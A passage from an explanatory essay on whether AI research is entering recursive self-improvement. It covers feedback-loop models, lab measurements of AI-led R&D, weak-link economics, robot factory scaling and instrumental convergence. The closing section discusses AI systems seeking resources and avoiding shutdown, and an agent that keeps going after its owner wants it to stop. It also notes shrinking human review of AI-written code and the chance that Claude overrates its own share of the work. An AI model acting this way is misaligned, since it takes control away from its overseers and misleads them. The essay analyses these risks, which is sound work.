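To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into a product of three numbers:

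return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They estimate the return to research from growth rates. Efficiency, the number of researchers and the number of chips have each roughly tripled every year. In the long run, then, one per cent more effort goes with about one per cent more efficiency, a return of about 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Multiplying the computing used in training by about 2.7 has typically raised the score by 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing. One extra point then corresponds to about 15 per cent more efficiency.

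The remaining number is the effect of capability on research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence. But we can work out how large it has to be from the other two. If a 15 per cent gain in efficiency produces one more point, that point has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive, or the effect gets smaller each time round the loop. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's research would have to become 15 per cent more productive when its staff switched from one to the other.

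Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score has in fact raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown convincingly that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff said that it made them four times as productive. Sixteen successive gains of 9 per cent multiply to about four, while reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure an overestimate, and labour is only one input to research, so the true effect per point was probably below 9 per cent.

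The paper's conclusion that the loops are not yet strong enough is reasonable, but it depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that efficiency triples each year. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold each year when every stage of training is included. Using that estimate in the formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below 9 per cent.

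The other assumption is that an average over 16 points is a good guide to the present. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have brought a gain of about 19 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think that the effect has been rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

Even a strong loop might improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help with AI research, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The condition for acceleration includes only the narrow ones. Machines might keep getting better at making training more efficient while making little progress at running a business. Broad capabilities would then accelerate only if each gain in efficiency kept improving them by nearly as much as before.

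However, narrow progress could spread to other tasks. An agent trying to raise its score might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to update their weights during use. This would make them better at almost everything and remove the main obstacle to accumulation.

Acceleration can also come in spurts. Suppose that training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates all the computing that process needs, training becomes only twice as efficient. The loop then stalls until AI can also improve the other process. Some methods also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast by using the rest.

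The model also has slower loops, in which more capable AI systems bring in revenue that pays for the chips and data to build still more capable ones. The strengths of these loops add to that of the core loop, so the total could pass the threshold even if the core loop alone would not. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies already reinvest revenue in this way, although investors still supply most of the money. They leave these loops out of their calculation because building data centres takes longer than writing programs.

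### A reproduction number for improvements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches nearly the same condition from a different direction. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people each patient infects, to tell whether an outbreak will grow. Burtsev defines a similar number for improvements in AI:

reproduction number = χ*a*/σ

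Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability increases. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a greater amount of later improvement. In the notation of the idea production function, χ*a* corresponds to *mh* and σ to 1 − *n*, so the number is above 1 exactly when *mh* + *n* is above 1.

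A loop below the threshold still multiplies its inputs, but only up to a limit, as in Turing's atomic pile. Cunningham and colleagues' figures put the strength of the AI loop at a little under 0.6. If other inputs grow steadily, a loop of that strength eventually makes progress more than twice as fast as it would be without the loop, but progress does not keep accelerating on its own.

Burtsev similarly warns that the speed of progress doesn't show whether the reproduction number is above 1. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up everything, including how quickly the easy ideas run out, but in his basic model it doesn't change the number. Conversely, a number just above 1 produces acceleration so gradual that it looks like ordinary progress.

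His model also includes a delay that the worked example leaves out. An improvement contributes to research only after a company has built it into a new system. If the reproduction number is 2 and this takes six months, an initial gain can double at most once every six months, however much research the company does in between. Faster thinking alone therefore can't produce the worked example's hourly doublings.

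Burtsev simulates four levels of feedback to illustrate the range of outcomes. He assumes that the present approach to AI has a ceiling and that research gets harder as systems approach it. He puts AI with broad human competence halfway to the ceiling and far superhuman AI 80 per cent of the way. He sets 2050 as the date when AI would reach broad human competence without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys.

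| Feedback | Highest reproduction number | Years to halfway | Years to 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| Weak | 0.2 | 21 | 74 |
| Just above the threshold | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| Strong | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| Very strong | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

In all four cases with feedback, the number ends up below 1 because research near the ceiling becomes too hard. When feedback is just above the threshold, this happens well before the halfway point, but the brief period above 1 still makes the second date 71 years earlier. A major new idea could raise the ceiling and start another period above 1.

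Burtsev chose the levels of feedback to show different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured them, so the dates are not forecasts. The table is more useful for showing that feedback shortens the later stretch far more than the earlier one. We can therefore infer little about how long the next stage would take from the time it takes to reach human competence.

Burtsev also shows that several companies can pass the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of an equivalent improvement at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold, but together they turn one improvement into 1.1. In his simulations, laboratories that share their advances take 2.8 years to get from the first level to the second, while closed ones take 6.1, even though he gives the sharing laboratories 20 per cent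 less research effort. This result supports Hanson's view that improvements spreading between competitors matter more than one system improving itself. It also means measurements from a single company could miss part of the loop.

### How much of the work machines do

AI companies began publishing such measurements in 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Epoch AI designed the index's scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

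In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or higher, and none had reached AL5.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal messages and documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, and that no standard method exists. Claude could inflate the 26% figure by overrating its own part in a project, although the same bias would probably have affected the February figure.

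Even a perfect index would not measure speed. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining steps would become the bottleneck. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress.

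OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 hours for every hour of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing on agents each day.

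These figures measure effort, and OpenAI itself warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than these figures imply. Researchers ran more experiments, but they also had many more chips. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. The "intern" is therefore evidence that machines can do much of the work between choosing a question and interpreting the result.

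Judgement may be improving as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares research decisions by Claude with those of human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. But these were separate decisions within projects that people had set up. The agents that worked on the NeurIPS questions used a later model, but they did badly when they had to make a long series of such decisions with nobody to correct them.

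### How much faster research has become

Early estimates of the speedup came mostly from surveys. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Such self-reports are unreliable. In a 2025 experiment by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them, though they believed the tools had helped. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for relying on a similar survey and for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI does all of the research.

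In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026)).

In November METR published an outside estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), after getting access to internal evidence. In AP's summary of the main finding (2026), Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably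 explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

This does not necessarily contradict what Anthropic said in August. METR's estimate came two months later, and it compares the present with the past, while Anthropic's compares research with AI to research without it. Part of the increase could have come from more chips and staff. If AI accounted for all of the increase, it would have doubled the speed of research. If AI accounted for only slightly more than half, progress without AI would have been nearly 1.5 times the old rate, and AI would have made research only about a third faster.

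METR's finding matters more than the earlier measurements because it concerns what the research achieved and an outside organisation made the judgement. But readers can check little of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that publishing it could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The trend also relies on unreleased models. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old rate.

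Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A doubling in speed supports that only weakly, since a loop of strength 0.5 would eventually produce the same doubling and then stop accelerating. In full recursive self-improvement, each new model would add more to the speed of research than the one before. A single estimate with a range of 1.3 to 3 can't show whether this is happening, but repeated estimates could. For now, the public sees most of this evidence only when companies choose to release it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the evidence is insufficient for forecasting where automated AI research is heading. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* finds good evidence that companies are automating their research, but much less evidence of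 how far this speeds up AI progress.

The most useful missing number may be how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research, compared with spending on staff and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this, though it is an ordinary item of company accounts. A company that keeps its costs down will spend more on whichever input contributes most, so the share spent on running models would help to show how much the core loop depends on machine labour. OpenAI has revealed only that the part of its research computing that goes to internal programming agents grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026, without saying how small it was at the start.

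## How inventions turn into machine influence

Faster AI research gives a company more inventions, but an invention changes little until somebody uses it. A warehouse could adopt FunSearch's bin-packing rule within days, because a program can test the rule and the warehouse already runs on software. A new drug takes much longer. Suppose chemists need one year to find a promising molecule, two to test it in cells and animals, six to try it on patients and one to get it approved. A machine that found the molecule in an afternoon would cut the total from ten years to nine. After that, a factory still has to make the drug, and doctors have to learn about it and trust it.

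A long wait delays the effects of inventions, but it doesn't by itself limit how many inventions reach use. If machines found 1,000 good molecules a year and hospitals could test them all, 1,000 new drugs a year would start to arrive nine years later. But if hospitals had only enough staff and volunteers to start 50 trials a year, the other 950 molecules would have to wait. Much of the disagreement about rapid expansion is over which steps only take time and which also limit how many inventions can be put to use each year.

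### Granted, owned and acquired influence

People can give machines influence by using them for work or letting them make decisions. Owners can gain power through their machines, as a state with an automated arms industry would. A system might also acquire money, computers or control for its own purposes.

A machine can be given influence, add to its owners' power, or seek influence for itself, and each can happen without the others. A hospital that lets a program choose treatments gives it a lot of influence, even if the program seeks nothing. An automated arms industry could make a government far stronger while people still made every decision. Adoption figures measure the influence machines have been given, and arguments about slow diffusion mostly concern how fast that influence can grow. The case for self-expanding industry is mainly about what owners would gain. None of this shows that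 a machine would try to acquire anything for itself, which would need a separate argument about the machine's goals.

### Weak links

Suppose a process takes ten hours, and machines make 80 per cent of it instantaneous but leave the rest unchanged. The process now takes two hours, so it is five times as fast. Better machines for the automated steps would not speed it up further, but halving the remaining two hours would make it ten times as fast as it was originally.

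Economists call the slow steps *weak links*. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the whole economy. (Jones is the economist behind the idea production function.) They ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. Their answer is

output after / output before = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

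where *s* is the automated tasks' share of the economy's costs and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they take to be below 1. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the US economy, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that machines take over half of all paid work, which accounts for a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3, the value they prefer, output rises by less than a fifth.

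That last figure is low partly because the calculation holds the amount of every other kind of work fixed. If half the workforce lost its work to machines, many of those people would presumably do something else. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, output would rise by about 48 per cent under the same formula. This is still modest for infinite productivity, but the result depends heavily on where the freed workers go.

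Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, and these simulations do let workers move. They include a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and the ideas bring more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace across private business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and income becomes infinite before 2060. But if people must always do a small but essential part of the work, growth eventually falls to a low rate, because Jones and Tonetti assume that people become only 0.5 per cent more productive each year.

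The two simulations cover almost the whole range of opinion, so the model does little to narrow it. The model is more useful for showing that the outcome depends on the last few tasks to be automated. The historical data behind it are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call "heroic".

*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones will consider. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links.

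### What happened to software

Software is a good place to look for weak links because AI has changed it more than any other industry and each stage of the work leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

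| Stage | Output after adoption, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain is smaller at stages closer to the user. Demirer and colleagues think people slow down the later stages, where they review changes and decide what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, close to the value Jones and Tonetti use. The fall from 17.3 to 2.8 probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because AI tools can write unnecessarily long code and nobody would want 17 times as much code. The fall from 2.8 to 1.3 is harder to discount.

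Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch, measured by ratings or downloads, has not risen. The new apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

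He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied one such company from the inside. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the order. The paper's more cautious estimate, which removes the effect of company-wide changes, attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

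The typical pull request nearly doubled in length, even though a target can tempt people to split their work into smaller pieces. The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising with use.

Reviewers at He and colleagues' company could not keep up. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People also commented less on the pull requests they did review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 developers, found the same pressure elsewhere, with 78 per cent saying that more pull requests needed review since AI-written ones became common.

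The company therefore got past its bottleneck by handing part of that work to machines. He and his colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, although this measure would miss security flaws or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Within ten months of the order, AI was writing about 90 per cent of the pull requests and checking most of them. Nobody knows whether customers got twice as much useful software. But machines' share of the work and of the decisions rose enormously, which gave them more influence whether or not output kept pace.

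*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, but that this raised developers' code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. The influence people grant to machines can evidently grow much faster than the economy does.

### The case for slow diffusion

Software developers already work on computers and can undo most mistakes, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the rest of the economy will take decades to change. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations adapting to those products. They say that even if AI research sped up without limit, the later stages would not speed up by much.

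One obstacle is safety. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant the doctor already suspected an infection. Such failures show up only in real use, and regulators respond by demanding more tests.

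Learning from real use is also slow when mistakes can cause serious harm. Self-driving cars improve through a loop of practice and correction much like AlphaZero's, but the process took over two decades instead of a few hours because developers couldn't put large numbers of unsafe cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect learning to be similarly slow wherever it requires experiments on people, from drug trials to economic policy.

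Organisations may also have to change before they benefit much from an invention. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity. Factory owners had simply put them into buildings laid out for steam. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed people.

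A study by He and colleagues gives some support to the parallel. AI raised output by 44 per cent in code that the company had begun since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older code, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. The newer code also uses more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference.

Narayanan and Kapoor's adoption figures are less persuasive now. They point out that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. The company with the doubling order went from almost no AI-written pull requests to about 90 per cent in less than a year. It was an unusually favourable place for AI, but adoption can clearly take less than 40 years.

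A more basic reply is that earlier technologies could not help with their own adoption. A dynamo couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI system good enough to replace an engineer could also help to plan the new layout, write the manuals and train the staff. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may at first be gradual, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of past technologies. The reasoning seems sound, but it leaves open how much of the delay comes from work that AI could do, and how much from people who have to agree, trust or wait.

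### Inventing a way round

Weak-link calculations usually treat the slow steps as fixed, but inventors often remove them. If drug trials take six years because doctors must wait to see who falls ill, somebody might discover a blood test that predicts the outcome after six months. In the ten-hour process, a machine has good reason to work on the last two hours, because each improvement there now matters much more than before. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent economic model with bottlenecks in which growth can still become explosive if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

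This has limits. To learn whether a blood test predicts illness six years later, researchers have to follow some patients for six years, unless old records hold the answer. The steps that remain longest will also tend to be those that are hard to improve by invention, such as persuading a town to accept a power line. An inventive machine can help with persuasion, but people may reasonably not want it to.

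### Factories that build factories

The strongest opposing case is about physical production. A country can't quickly add workers, so building twice as many factories today would leave half of them unstaffed. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) argues that robots would remove this limit. He assumes that AI can do any cognitive work as well and as cheaply as people can, and that it could also control robots. He thinks a humanoid robot would cost tens of thousands of dollars. If one costs $30,000, works day and night and replaces labour at $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

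To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder uses *input-output tables*, in which the US government records how much each industry buys from every other. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys ore, electricity and machinery, and other industries buy its aluminium. Binder takes the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaces workers with robots and chips. He then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself, assuming no new technology.

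*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts from the robots that factories make today. The table compares the paper's figures with Binder's estimates.

| What grows | Doubling time | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Automated economy (Binder) | about 1 year | Reinvests nearly everything |
| The same, with construction delays | under 2 years | Reinvests nearly everything |
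| The same, serving people too | 20 months | Reinvests half its output |
| The same, without fossil fuels | nearer 2 years than 1 | At present costs |
| Humanoid robots, 2022–2025 | 6 months | From a tiny base, to about 16,000 a year |
| Robotic arms, 2022–2025 | about 8 years | An established market, about 570,000 a year |

Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for even faster growth, with the economy doubling every week. Their scenario begins with AI directing human workers, continues with machines that copy themselves, and ends with manufacturing that places individual atoms. The last stage needs technology that nobody has, so weekly doubling is far more speculative than Binder's figures.

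Binder and Jones disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may do for decades include comforting a patient with dementia and running a kindergarten. Such work counts towards national income, and it could hold income down for a long time. Binder calculates how fast machines can make steel, chips and more machines, which doesn't depend on such work. He says that even if people had to do one task in 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is the weak-link calculation again, with 95 per cent of the process automated instead of 80, but Binder considers a 20-fold increase large.

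The start would be slower than the doubling times imply. Binder himself thinks total production would take several years to double the first time, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Denain and Rivière studied this early phase. A robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and usually more than two years elsewhere. Humanoid robots also need precision gearboxes at their joints, and the world makes only enough of the scarcest kinds for about 500,000 robots a year.

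If demand for robots soared at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly turn out 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Billions of people do physical work, so that would be less than one new robot a year for every hundred workers. The estimate leaves out robots helping to build robots, which would matter more after the first few waves of production.

The main doubt about Binder's argument is that it starts from machines that can do all human cognitive work, without showing that they will be built. He says current systems are not close. His tables also include what factories use up, such as ore and electricity, but not the length of planning disputes or the extent of local opposition to mines. He replies that regulation would delay the build-out without stopping it, since permissive places would grow rich and others would follow. That may be true over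 20 years, but it is less obviously true over five.

### What owners would gain

If self-expanding industry arrives, its owners would gain power long before the world grew rich. Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means producing four times as much. Suppose one country makes a quarter of the world's goods and its output starts to double yearly, while output elsewhere grows by 3 per cent. In less than two years, it would be producing more than all other countries combined. Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could achieve decisive dominance in this way. If improvements spread quickly among rivals, as Hanson expects, the lead would be smaller.

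Binder also worries that citizens could lose influence over their governments. They have had some influence because governments needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A government that could get both revenue and an army from machines would need its people much less, as some states with large oil revenues already do. Binder does not think this is inevitable, because the same machines could build houses and hospitals.

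AI could cause harm before any of this growth happens. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because production needs every link in the chain to hold, while an attacker only has to break one. Someone with a system that is brilliant at hacking but poor at everything else could seriously damage a bank or a virus laboratory, even though it would add little to national income.

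### Whether machines would gather resources for themselves

None of these arguments requires a machine to want anything. The claim that machines would seek influence of their own goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the general idea *instrumental convergence*. In outline:

1. A system has a goal that it pursues over a long time.
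2. Money, computing power and energy help with almost any such goal, and so does staying switched on.
3. A capable planner will notice this.
4. It will therefore try to get these things, unless its goal or its circumstances give it a reason not to.

A system whose only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible does not seek power for its own sake. But a second data centre would let it prove more theorems, and turning it off would stop it from proving any more.

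Inventiveness makes the argument more worrying in two ways. An uninventive system can gather resources only by known methods, and people have had time to guard against those methods with locks, laws and passwords. An inventive one might find a flaw no defender has thought of, or earn money honestly from a product nobody else can make. An inventive system would also depend less on people. At present, a system that alienated everybody would soon lose its electricity and spare parts, but in Binder's automated economy, machines would supply both.

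The main objection is that the usefulness of resources does not show that a system would pursue them. That depends on what it wants, how far ahead it plans and what the attempt would cost. Somebody who wants a cup of tea could make tea more reliably with a billion dollars, but doesn't try to get a billion dollars first. J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher, examined the claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that rational agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to protect those desires and to keep their options open, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources. (Resources often do bring options, so the two may be hard to separate in practice.)

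Most present agents have jobs that end. The Claude agents that worked on the NeurIPS questions would have benefited from more experiments, but they stopped with over half of their model budget unspent. This is slight evidence against the idea that every capable planner seeks more resources, though it may only show that they misjudged when they were finished. It is weaker evidence about agents with open-ended jobs. If a company wants an agent to run a business for years and make as much profit as it can, the agent could always use more resources. It would gather them because its owner told it to, and the danger would be that it kept going when the owner wanted it to stop.

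In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, external to it. A bank can refuse a payment and an engineer can refuse a change to a program, whatever the system's goals are. This protection works as long as someone checks. Even with no hostile machine to deal with, engineers at the company that He and colleagues studied had too much to read, and the share of pull requests on which a person commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent.
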